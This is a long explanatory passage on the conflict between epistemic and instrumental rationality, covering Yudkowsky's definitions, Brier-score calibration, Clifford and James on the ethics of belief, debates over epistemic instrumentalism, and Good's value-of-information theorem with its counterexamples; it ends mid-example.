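# Instrumental and Epistemic Rationality: When Goals Conflict with Accurate Beliefs, and What Became of the Rationality Movement's Concern with Truth

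## Two meanings of "rational" and the movement that adopted both

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs in ways that systematically improve their accuracy. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that systematically achieve one's goals. A person who wants either usually needs the other, because a plan depends on the facts it assumes. But the two can conflict, since people sometimes benefit from holding a false belief or telling a lie. Philosophers and psychologists study such conflicts in general, and the conflicts also matter in practice to the rationality movement, a community that grew from the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members, who call themselves rationalists, set out to get better at both kinds of rationality, and many came to see preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the most important goal to apply them to. People disagree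 about whether rationalists remained concerned with accuracy as they pursued that goal.

### Accurate maps and "winning"

Members of the movement usually cite an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, for the distinction. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), he compares a person's beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. Someone whose map shows a bookcase where the room has none will go to fetch a book and come back disappointed. Epistemic rationality means making the map accurate. Instrumental rationality is "sending the future where you want it to go", which he sometimes calls "winning".

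Yudkowsky writes that people can pursue truth without being certain, by making their beliefs more likely to be accurate. Winning, in his sense, need not come at others' expense, because what a person values can include other people. Someone who drags a child off a railway track instead of running to safety has not failed at instrumental rationality if she cares more about the child than about the risk.

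Yudkowsky uses the same two standards as experimental psychologists. Probability theory governs degrees of belief. For example, nobody should think it more probable that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz than that Bill plays jazz, because every accountant who plays jazz is also a person who plays jazz. Decision theory governs choice. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Nobody can do these calculations in full for most real problems, so Yudkowsky also describes an art of learning one's own flaws and overcoming biases, which includes avoiding self-deception.

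The distinction is much older than the essay. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, a survey of the philosophy and psychology of reasoning, connects it with Aristotle's classification of the virtues. Philosophers usually contrast epistemic with practical rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the instrumental kind, taking suitable means to one's ends, as at least a part of the practical kind. The two standards differ in the goal they concern, which is true belief for epistemic rationality and whatever else the person wants for practical rationality. Rysiew rejects the view that one applies to beliefs and the other to actions, because one can also ask whether holding a belief serves the believer's other goals. The two standards can therefore conflict, since the same belief can meet one and fail the other.

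Psychologists also used the distinction, and Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto, who builds tests of rational thinking, treated it as common ground among cognitive scientists in *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2009). He borrowed a short version from the psychologist Ken Manktelow, in which epistemic rationality concerns "what is true" and instrumental rationality "what to do". He also endorsed Jonathan Baron's view that rational thinking is whatever kind of thinking best helps people achieve their goals. Baron wrote that if carefully breaking the laws of logic led to eternal happiness, then breaking them would be rational. His definition evaluates thinking only by how well it serves people's goals, and philosophers disagree about whether we have any further reason to be accurate.

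Instrumental rationality in this narrow sense involves no judgment of the goals themselves. Stanovich concedes in Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* that Hitler might count as rational under a theory that takes desires as given, so long as he pursued his aims consistently.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Beliefs come in degrees, so a test of accuracy has to assess how confident people are as well as what they assert. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about eighty of them.

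In an early check of this kind, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). It rained half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, 29% of the time when it was between 40% and 59%, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. Rain was more frequent when the forecasters thought it more likely, but they overstated its chances in every band except the lowest.

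Brier also proposed what is now called the Brier score. In its modern form, the score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
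|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2 and his scores are double those on the modern scale. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart, and so said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale.

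Brier's aim was a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The squaring achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *p* but announces *q*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she announces, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 80%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.16. Announcing 100% raises that to 0.20, and announcing 50% raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score proper if an honest forecast gives the best expected result. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the unsquared gap is not proper and favours extreme forecasts. Under that score, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for an honest forecast and only 0.20 for announcing 100%.

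Good calibration does not by itself show that someone knows much. Kolassa splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution is the credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on the events. In his example of 64 predictions, 30 of the events occurred. The penalty was 0.012, the credit 0.061 and the uncertainty 0.249, for a score of 0.199. Someone who predicted the overall rate of 47% every time would have had perfect calibration but no resolution, and a worse score of 0.249.

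### Why the two kinds usually go together

A plan based on false beliefs tends to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin. Her intention fits her desire and her belief, but acting on it will not get her what she wants.

Errors of probability do the same damage less visibly. Stanovich gives a medical example in Big Questions Online. A virus infects one person in a thousand. A test for it detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive is infected, their most common answer is 95%. The right answer is about 2%, since a thousand tests would yield one true positive and roughly fifty false ones. Suppose that an unpleasant treatment is worth having only if the chance of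 infection exceeds 10%. A patient who believes the common answer will accept the treatment, while one who calculates the chance correctly will wait for a second test. The two patients may have the same goals and reason equally well about how to achieve them, and differ only because the first got the probability wrong.

Stanovich (2018) makes this point in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* when he says that actions which fulfil our goals need beliefs "properly calibrated to the world". *Cognitive success*, a philosophical paper on the norms of reasoning, argues more generally that finding many possibly relevant truths with little effort is useful for almost any practical purpose.

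Accurate beliefs do not guarantee good choices, however. In an experiment that Big Questions Online recounts, people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When a second group was offered the same programmes, worded as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, most took the gamble. The wording changed the choice, which could happen without anyone being mistaken about the numbers. Stanovich therefore tests for such framing effects under instrumental rationality, and for overconfidence and neglect of base rates (the mistake in the virus case) under epistemic rationality.

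### Three ways they can part

A false belief can help the person who holds it. Suppose a job applicant has a 20% chance of an offer and sounds hesitant when she knows this. If she convinces herself that the chance is 60%, she speaks more easily, which raises the real chance to 30%. She is now more likely to get the job, but her belief is less accurate, and its expected Brier score has worsened from 0.16 to 0.30. This is self-deception, which means holding a belief against one's evidence because it is pleasant or useful. If her confidence had raised the real chance to 60%, her belief would have become accurate and there would be no conflict. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because she will use the same belief for other decisions. For example, she may not apply elsewhere if she thinks an offer is likely.

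Ignorance can help even when it involves no false belief. A football fan who has recorded a match avoids the news until she has watched the recording. She might put her team's chance of having won at 50%, and over many such evenings that figure might be perfectly calibrated. She gives up resolution, which one glance at a headline would provide, because she wants the suspense.

A person can also benefit from causing a false belief in someone else. A man selling his car knows that the gearbox is failing. He truthfully tells the buyer about the new tyres and the full service record, and lets her conclude that the car is sound. Deception in this sense means deliberately causing false beliefs in others, whether by lying or by choosing which truths to tell. It need not make the deceiver's own beliefs less accurate. The seller knows the state of the gearbox, and he also needs to predict fairly accurately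 what the buyer will infer.

Epistemic rationality as Yudkowsky defines it concerns the accuracy of one's own beliefs, so the definition alone gives the seller no reason to be candid. His reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as concern for the buyer or the consequences of her finding out. The charge that a group no longer sees the world accurately is therefore separate from the charge that it misleads others, and a group can be guilty of either one alone. A record of its forecasts helps test the first charge, and comparing what its members say in private with what they say in public helps test the second. In practice, misleading others may also make the group's own beliefs less accurate, since newcomers who learn from its public statements will come to believe any distortions in them.

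### The rationality movement

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on human rationality, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong as a community blog, with his earlier posts as its founding texts. Two non-profit organisations are closely associated with it, and the aims of both have shifted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, works on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on rationality techniques. The movement also overlaps with effective altruism, whose adherents try to use evidence to find out how to do the most good, and then do it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents identified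 as effective altruists, and in a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong.

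## Whether the duty to believe accurately depends on one's goals

Most people would say that someone who believes something against the evidence has made a mistake, even if the belief benefits him. Philosophers disagree about why. Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that reasons to believe accurately come from the believer's goals, so accuracy matters as a means to those goals. Opponents hold that evidence gives people reasons for belief regardless of what they want. The answer affects how to judge a person or group that benefits from a false belief.

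### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

The English mathematician William Clifford made the classic case for a strict duty in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). In his example, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He suspects that she is unsafe, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that she has come through many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board, and he sincerely comes to believe that she is sound. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because his evidence gave him "no right to believe" that she was safe. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since his guilt depends on how he came by the belief.

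One might object that the shipowner's fault was letting the ship sail, since he could have kept his belief and still had the ship inspected. Clifford agrees that he should have had it inspected, but doubts that a man who is already sure can investigate fairly. He then extends the duty to everyone, arguing that no belief is wholly private. People act on their beliefs and pass them on, and a man who believes comfortable things on poor evidence becomes credulous and makes his neighbours readier to deceive him. Clifford's rule has no exceptions, but his main argument for it is that credulity harms society, so he defends accuracy largely as a means to something else people want.

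The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims. Someone who cares only about avoiding errors can do so by believing nothing. James compared Clifford to a general who would rather keep his soldiers out of battle forever than risk one wound.

Suppose that a true belief has value *T*, a false one has value −*E*, and suspending judgment has value zero. Believing a claim that has probability *p* then has an average value of *pT* − (1 − *p*)*E*, so it is better than suspending judgment when *p* is greater than *E*/(*T* + *E*). If an error is nine times as bad as a truth is good, one should believe only what is more than 90% likely; if the two count equally, the threshold is 50%. Evidence helps determine *p* but cannot determine the ratio of *E* to *T*, and James thought that people's choice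 of ratio expresses their hopes and fears. The choice matters less to someone who holds beliefs in degrees, since she can be 70% confident in a claim without having to decide whether to believe it outright, though she may still have to act one way or the other.

James permits belief without sufficient evidence only on questions that evidence cannot settle, and only when both answers have some appeal, the choice is unavoidable, the stakes are high, and the opportunity is unlikely to return. He thought that scientific questions almost never meet these conditions but that religious faith does, because a person who waits for proof loses the benefits of faith as surely as one who rejects it. His argument does not excuse the shipowner, since an inspection would have largely settled whether the ship was seaworthy.

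James also pointed to beliefs that help make themselves true. A man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him behaves warmly, so she comes to like him. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else joins him. If all the passengers expected the others to join them, they would resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. These cases support self-deception less than they seem to, because a belief that makes itself true is accurate, as with the job applicant's confidence.

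### Whether truth has value of its own

Clifford and James both assumed that truth is worth having, but in 1990 the philosopher Stephen Stich denied that true belief has any special value. In one of his examples, retold in Wrenn's *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, a traveller whose flight will crash would be better off with a false belief about the departure time. The example refutes the claim that true beliefs always benefit the believer. It is weaker as an argument against following the evidence, because the traveller cannot know beforehand which mistake would save him, and someone regularly wrong about departure times would mostly miss safe flights.

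Wrenn adds that the example cannot show truth to be worthless in itself, because something can be good and still matter less than staying alive. But he ends up close to Stich's view with a different argument. Nobody wants to know whether the number of blades of grass in Wrenn's back yard is prime, and nobody seems to be making a mistake by not wanting to. Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, who think that truth is good in itself, answer that we merely have more urgent things to do. They argue that a being with unlimited time and intellect would be better for knowing about the grass, just as omniscience is better than merely knowing everything useful. Wrenn replies that a value we can detect only when nothing else is at stake gives us no reason to give up anything else for it, and he suspects that truth has no value in itself.

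If he is right, a defender of accuracy needs some other argument than the worth of truth, and usefulness is the obvious candidate.

### Kelly's objection: the film's ending

W. V. Quine described the norms of good reasoning as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". The best-known version of instrumentalism, published by Hilary Kornblith in 1993, does not even require a desire for truth. According to McGrath's *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, any set of desires will do, provided that whoever has them uses beliefs to weigh costs and benefits, because anyone who does this needs true beliefs to get what they want.

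Thomas Kelly attacked this family of views in 2003. His argument runs as follows.

1. If instrumentalism is correct, a person has a reason to believe something on the evidence only if believing the truth about it would serve one of his goals.
2. For many propositions, people have no such goal. Kelly had no interest in which hand Bertrand Russell wrote with, and he positively wanted not to know how a certain film ended until he had seen it.
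3. Suppose that someone tells him the ending anyway. He now has as much reason to believe it as anybody else who was listening.
4. His reason therefore does not come from his goals.

Instrumentalists and their opponents disagree about the third step. Kelly's wish for suspense gives him a reason to avoid reviews and cover his ears, and nobody disputes that goals can settle which questions are worth investigating. His claim is about what happens after the evidence has arrived, when it would be odd to treat the wish for suspense as a reason to doubt what he has just heard.

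Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, describe a case with higher stakes. Alexei finds very good evidence that his wife Anna is having an affair. He knows that if he believes it, he will turn cold towards her and they will divorce, which would destroy him. So he convinces himself that she is faithful. Kelly's filmgoer loses only some suspense by believing the truth, whereas Alexei would lose his marriage. Yet most people would still say that Alexei is not believing as he should.

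### Replies on behalf of instrumentalism

Adam Leite, defending instrumentalists in 2007, accused Kelly of assuming what he needed to prove. Leite argued that what the evidence supports is a separate question from what a person ought to believe. Someone may have overwhelming evidence about a matter too trivial to be worth forming an opinion on, and she would not be irrational for forming none. Kelly (2007) replied in *Evidence and Normativity* that having evidence for a claim already is having a reason to think it true. If a person could have the evidence without the reason, it would not be strange to say, "I have overwhelming evidence that it will rain, but no reason to think so."

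Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, partly agree with each. They compare evidence with financial reasons. If buying a lottery ticket maximises the buyer's expected winnings, there is a financial reason to buy it, even when the buyer is a monk who has no use for money. Likewise, evidence provides a reason relative to the goal of believing the truth, whether or not a given person has that goal, but it is a reason *for her* only if she does. They think Kelly's sentence about the rain sounds strange because people in conversation normally assume that everyone wants the truth.

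This answers the film case, because the filmgoer who believes what he hears meets the epistemic standard whatever his wishes. But he has no reason of his own to care about meeting it, just as the monk has no reason to care about expected winnings. Kelly wanted the filmgoer himself to have a reason to believe, whereas Brössel and colleagues give only a standard by which others can assess his belief.

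Another defence, which Cowie (2014) calls the Argument from Coincidence in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, challenges instrumentalism's opponents. Believing in line with the evidence is generally useful, and there are also reasons to do it. An instrumentalist can explain why these go together, since she thinks the reasons come from the usefulness. Cowie argues that instrumentalism's opponents have to treat the match as an embarrassing coincidence. This is a good reason to look for some connection between evidence and usefulness, but it does less to explain the film case, where believing in line with the evidence is no longer useful and the reason to do it seems to remain.

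Kornblith's argument depends on something like the claim that following the evidence is always useful. Hannon and Woodard, who are instrumentalists themselves, find this hard to believe. They imagine a man who decides, on no evidence, that Central Park has exactly 1,765,920 blades of grass. He has believed badly, but the error would frustrate his goals only in a far-fetched scenario. Some philosophers argue instead that following the evidence is useful as a general policy, so the policy binds even in exceptional cases. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a map because it is usually right, despite having good reason to think it will lead one astray this time.

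### Norms that serve the community

Hannon and Woodard's own solution is to base the duty on the community's goals rather than the individual's. Nobody can discover everything they need to know, so people rely on what others tell them, which is risky if the others believe whatever is easy or pleasant. A community therefore has an interest in getting all its members to follow the same rules for forming beliefs, because each can then accept another's conclusion without rechecking the evidence. People enforce the rules by criticising those who break them and trusting them less afterwards.

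On this account, Alexei cannot excuse himself by saying that the false belief is good for his marriage, just as a driver cannot excuse himself by saying that he was in a hurry. The rule exists for everyone's benefit, and he is subject to it whatever he wants. Hannon and Woodard call epistemic norms "inescapable", meaning that others may properly hold him to them, but they deny that the norms automatically give each person a reason to obey. They chose this position partly because of an objection to Michelle Dyke, who argued in 2021 that people's epistemic reasons derive from the aims of their communities. Her critics asked why a group's aims should give any particular member a reason, and Hannon and Woodard think she has no good answer. One of those critics, Willoughby, has an instrumentalist theory of his own. His *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2022) also explains the force of epistemic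 norms by the usefulness of conforming to them.

The social version keeps Clifford's most plausible point, that careless believers make poor informants, but drops his claim that every idle belief does harm. Hannon and Woodard assess norms by their usefulness to the community and regard the question of whether the norms are *true* as misguided. Awkwardly, this does not rule out norms that protect a shared error when the error serves the group's aim. An army, for example, might fight better if all its soldiers overrate their chances. Defenders of the theory would have to say that the army loses more through unreliable testimony than it gains in morale, which may be true of some armies and not others.

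They do have one argument that points this way. Following Bernard Williams, they suggest that people keep up habits of accuracy and sincerity only if they come to value them for their own sake. Those who ask on each occasion whether accuracy is worth the trouble will often decide that it is not, and then nobody can rely on them. The usefulness of the norm may thus depend on people not thinking of it as merely useful. (Sincerity towards other people raises moral questions about lying which a theory of belief cannot settle.)

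### Money for a false belief

Philosophers often test these views by imagining a bribe. Suppose a woman sees a coin land tails, and a man offers her a million pounds to believe that it landed heads. He has a reliable brain scanner, so she can't pretend. If she somehow became 90% confident of heads, she would get the million pounds, but her Brier score would be 0.81, whereas certainty of tails would have given her a perfect score of zero.

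Everyone can agree that the money gives her a reason to *want* the belief, and to swallow a pill that would produce it. The dispute is over whether it is also a reason to *believe*. Kelly and Nishi Shah argue that it is not. When someone considers whether to believe that the coin landed heads, she ends up considering whether it did, and the money is irrelevant to that. James had noticed that willpower doesn't help either, since nobody with two one-dollar bills can make himself believe that they add up to a hundred dollars. On this view, the bribe is like a payment for having a fast pulse, which would be a reason to do something that raises the pulse, such as running upstairs.

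Some philosophers, including Andrew Reisner and Susanna Rinard, accept that incentives can be reasons for the belief itself. Philosophers who hold this view can reply that someone can have a reason without being able to respond to it. A man terrified of flying may have an excellent reason to board a plane and still be unable to do it.

Pascal's wager is a much older bribe to believe, with eternal happiness as the reward. Pascal did not expect the calculation alone to convert unbelievers, so he told them to take holy water and have masses said, which would lead them to believe. This advice is about how to get oneself to believe, so both sides of the dispute can accept it.

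If the money is only a reason to take the pill, the woman can act wisely and end up with an irrational belief without contradiction, because one verdict is about her action and the other is about her belief. If the money is a reason to believe, it has to be weighed against her evidence. This is difficult because the two kinds of reason work differently. Evenly balanced evidence calls for suspending judgment, but evenly balanced benefits leave a person free to choose either option. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper argue in *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons* that a form of epistemic instrumentalism solves the problem. If both kinds of reason ultimately depend on goals, it may be possible to reach a single verdict.

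### One false belief for many true ones

In the bribe case the reward for the false belief is money, but it could instead be true beliefs. Selim Berker discusses a scientist who does not believe in God and applies for a grant from a religious foundation that funds only believers. The foundation would see through a lie, but if he could make himself believe, the grant would pay for research that gave him many true beliefs. Even someone who cared only about truth would therefore benefit from believing in God.

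Hilary Greaves has a stranger example with the advantage that one can calculate the score. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the child in front of her exists, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 50%. If she is certain that there is no such child, all ten will come out. In general, when her confidence in the visible child is *q*, the chance that the others come out is 1 − *q*/2. Emily knows all this and sets her other beliefs to match the chances. Her expected total Brier score over the eleven beliefs is

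(1 − *q*)² + 10 × (*q*/2)(1 − *q*/2) = 1 + 3*q* − 1.5*q*².

If she believes what she sees, *q* is 1 and her expected total is 2.5. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, *q* is 0 and the total is 1, the best score available, so denying one obvious fact makes her more accurate overall.

Hardly anyone thinks Emily ought to do this. Greaves tried several versions of decision theory with accuracy as the goal and found none that matched ordinary judgment in such cases. She took this as support for the view that promoting accuracy is different from being epistemically rational in the usual sense. Berker goes further and objects to sacrificing accuracy about one proposition for the sake of accuracy about others, just as critics of utilitarianism object to letting one person suffer for the greater benefit of others.

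These cases show that the definition Yudkowsky gave the rationality movement is ambiguous. "Systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs" could mean fitting each belief to the evidence for it, or making one's beliefs as accurate as possible overall. Normally the same habits achieve both. Brössel and colleagues avoid the problem, at least for single beliefs, by defining the relevant goal as having the truth about the proposition in question, so that truths about other things cannot compensate for an error about it. But an instrumentalist who does this has to explain why that goal should matter more than having more true beliefs overall.

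### Yudkowsky's three motives

Yudkowsky took a more practical approach. *Why Truth?*, which he wrote for people who wanted to reason better, gives three motives they might have for wanting the truth.

The first is curiosity. He admires its purity but worries that it fades too soon. A curious person may lose interest once a mystery has an attractive answer and never check whether the answer is right. Stories about gods and heroes satisfied people's curiosity for a very long time.

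Another motive for seeking truth is that it is useful. Someone who wants chocolate milk needs to know whether the local shop has any. Yudkowsky concedes that this motive may seem impure, but he defends it because practical aims provide an outside check on beliefs. An aeroplane that falls out of the sky is a sign that its designer made a mistake. He gives no real warning about this motive, though Alexei's case suggests one. Alexei's error is helping him, and failure corrects only the errors that get in the way of a person's goals.

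Yudkowsky is suspicious of the third motive, morality, which includes the belief that everyone has a duty to seek truth because society needs it. This is more or less Clifford's position. People who seek truth as a duty may learn the wrong duties. Yudkowsky's example is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who always stays calm and announces a 2.234% chance of survival in situations that the ship survives nine times out of ten. Someone who thinks of rationality as proper conduct can get the wrong answer and insist that he behaved properly instead of finding out what went wrong. Williams thought that accuracy could not survive as a shared practice unless people valued it for itself. Yudkowsky does not reject that ideal, but he trusts it less than a practical test, such as whether a plane stays in the air.

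### Two standards or one

On Kelly's view, Alexei is epistemically irrational because he believes against his evidence, but he may be practically rational because the belief saves his marriage. The two standards conflict, and calculating the consequences more carefully would not remove the conflict. Hannon and Woodard can also say that he gained by violating a norm, although for them the norm comes from what the community needs.

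Some accounts, such as Jonathan Baron's definition of rational thinking, judge beliefs only by whether they serve the believer's goals. By that standard, Alexei has made a mistake only if he misjudged the consequences, for instance by failing to consider that he might put his savings into a house with a woman who is about to leave him.

On the second view, whether self-deception is ever rational is largely a question of fact, but one the self-deceiver will find hard to answer. According to a well-known theorem, free information cannot make an ideal agent's decisions worse on average. But the theorem assumes that knowledge affects the outcome only through the agent's choices, and Alexei's knowledge would show in his face. So he might be right to prefer not to know. To find out, he needs an accurate estimate of how likely the affair is and how much overlooking it would harm him. Once he has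 deceived himself, he no longer has that estimate and can't check whether he decided correctly.

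## Models of when knowing more helps and when it hurts

The British statistician I. J. Good published the theorem about free information in 1967. Alexei's case breaks one of its assumptions. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have built models in which that assumption or another fails, and these models show fairly precisely when ignorance or error is beneficial.

### Good's theorem

Let *u* be the value of the outcome, *a* the action chosen and *e* whatever the information turns out to be. The theorem is

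E[max over *a* of E(*u* | *e*)] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u*).

The right side is the expected value of choosing the best action now. The left side is the expected value of waiting for the information and then choosing the best action, averaged over everything one might learn. The left side can't be smaller, because someone with the information can always ignore it and act as she would have without it. She will change her choice only when the information makes another action look better.

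Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government can set one tax regime for the whole United States or give each state the regime that is best for it. Tailoring does at least as well in every state as any uniform regime, so it does at least as well in total. Information is like the state boundaries because it allows a different choice in each case.

Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 120. Its expected value is −10, so an investor declines it and gets 0. Now suppose she can use a free test that is right 80% of the time, whether the investment is good or bad. Half the time the result will be favourable, and the investment's expected value will then be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 120 = 56. The other half of the time the result will be unfavourable, the expected value will be −76, and she will decline. The test therefore raises her expected result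 from 0 to half of 56, or 28.

She may still regret taking the test. There is a 10% chance that it will wrongly indicate that a bad investment is good, and she will lose 120 that she would otherwise have kept. The theorem shows only that she does at least as well on average. The test would be worth nothing if it were right less than about 54.5% of the time, because even a favourable result would not justify investing and she would decline whatever the result.

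Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners of Good's answer, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Apart from a technical condition on probabilities, which London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, include in their list, the theorem assumes that:

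- the information costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities;
- learning it affects the outcome only through the person's own choice, so it does not change how much she enjoys anything or how other people behave;
- when the time comes to choose, she will still have the aims she has now;
- she revises her beliefs correctly and can tell what she has learned.

### Misreading the evidence

Free information can harm someone who misjudges how reliable it is. If the investor believes the test is right 80% of the time when it is no better than a coin toss, she will invest half the time, in projects worth −10 on average. Her true expected result falls from 0 to −5, although she expects 28. Good's proof concerns what a person expects by her own estimates, so it does not guarantee that information will help someone whose estimates are wrong.

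In a stranger example from Ahmed and Salow, the person reasons correctly from what she sees. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position, so when it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes 67% confident of an even number and pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if she is right. She loses. She would also lose if the hand pointed to an even number, because she would then bet on odd. If she had not looked, she would have given even and odd a 50% chance each and refused both bets.

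The example works because she does not know exactly what her evidence is. If she did, she could work out that only a hand at 53 would give her that evidence. Many people will object that one can always tell what one's evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. The example threatens the theorem's generality more than its everyday use, since people rarely face such bets and much more often make the mistake of overrating a source.

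### Beliefs that please or frighten

Some information changes how much a person enjoys what she does next. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the novel's suspense. If she first finds out who the villain is, she will have to settle for the biography. One reader of his post replied that reading a novel whose ending one knows is a different act from reading it in suspense. If so, the information removes an option, which means the theorem doesn't apply and the case doesn't refute it.

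Fear can have the same effect, but only if a small chance of bad news causes less than proportional dread. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of an untreatable disease, and being certain she had it would cause her 100 units of dread. If dread is proportional to probability, she already feels 10 units. A test would give her a 10% chance of feeling 100 and a 90% chance of feeling none, which also averages 10, so dread gives her no reason to avoid it. But if a 10% risk causes only 2 units of dread, the test raises the average by 8, and she should take it only if knowing would improve her plans by more than that.

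The novel reader and the patient only avoid the truth, whereas Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) models people who hold false beliefs because looking forward to good outcomes makes them happy. Brunnermeier and Parker measure a person's well-being by her average happiness over her life, including the pleasure of anticipation. The drawback of optimism is that she has to act on it, so if she enjoys believing she will be rich, she will also save less.

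Brunnermeier and Parker's "Optimal Expectations" (2005) finds that a little optimism usually makes people better off. Someone with accurate beliefs already saves or invests the best amount, and a small departure from that amount does almost no harm, while even slight optimism adds noticeable pleasure. Suppose that overestimating one's chances by *b* percentage points adds 2*b* units of pleasure but loses *b*²/10 units through worse decisions. The first point of optimism adds 2 units and loses 0.1. The best amount is 10 points, which adds 20 units and loses 10. At 20 points the gain and loss are equal, and at 30 the person is 30 units worse off than she would be with accurate beliefs.

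In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset has a 75% chance of paying off well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. All of them misjudge the odds and take a risk they could have avoided.

In their main model, false beliefs never improve anyone's decisions. Every change in behaviour that optimism causes is a loss that the pleasure of optimism has to outweigh. The argument for optimism is therefore strongest for someone who wants to be happy and has few decisions to make. It does not apply to someone whose goal lies outside her own feelings, such as an engineer who wants a bridge to stay up.

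### A future self with weak will

People sometimes predict that they will misuse what they learn. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, modelled someone who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm her later. She can find out for free how harmful it is. But she always gives extra weight to immediate pleasure, and she cannot commit in advance to what she will do later.

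A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why a woman might choose not to learn how much smoking would harm her. Smoking tomorrow would give her 10 units of pleasure and later cause either 12 or 60 units of harm, with equal probability. Today she gives the pleasure and the harm full weight, so she wants not to smoke tomorrow, whichever harm she faces. Tomorrow, however, she will count the later harm at half its size. If she still doesn't know which harm she faces, she will expect 36 units, count them as 18, and not smoke. But if she learns that the harm is only 12 units, she will count it as 6 and smoke.

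If she stays ignorant, the expected harm is 36. Tomorrow it will feel like 18, which is more than 10, so she will abstain. If she learns that the harm is 60, she will also abstain. But if she learns that it is 12, it will feel like 6 and she will smoke, which is a loss of 2 by today's standards. The free information therefore has an expected value of −1.

Ignorance helps her only because the milder harm is between 10 and 20, large enough to make smoking a mistake but too small to stop her. If the milder harm were 4, she would be right to smoke after learning it, and the information would be worth 3.

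Carrillo and Mariotti proved that whenever their model has an equilibrium with strategic ignorance, it is better for the person's successive selves than the equilibrium in which she learns everything. She doesn't need to deceive herself. The smoker gives each level of harm a 50% chance, which is correct given her evidence, so she stays calibrated and gives up only resolution, like the football fan who avoids the news. Avoiding information can also serve the weaker self. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of diners ignored free calorie information, and interprets this as an excuse to overindulge.

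### Other people who react to what one knows

An antique dealer wants to buy a locked box at a house sale. The box is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to the seller, and either way it is worth 20 more to the dealer. If neither has looked inside, the dealer can buy it for 60, and each gains 10 on average.

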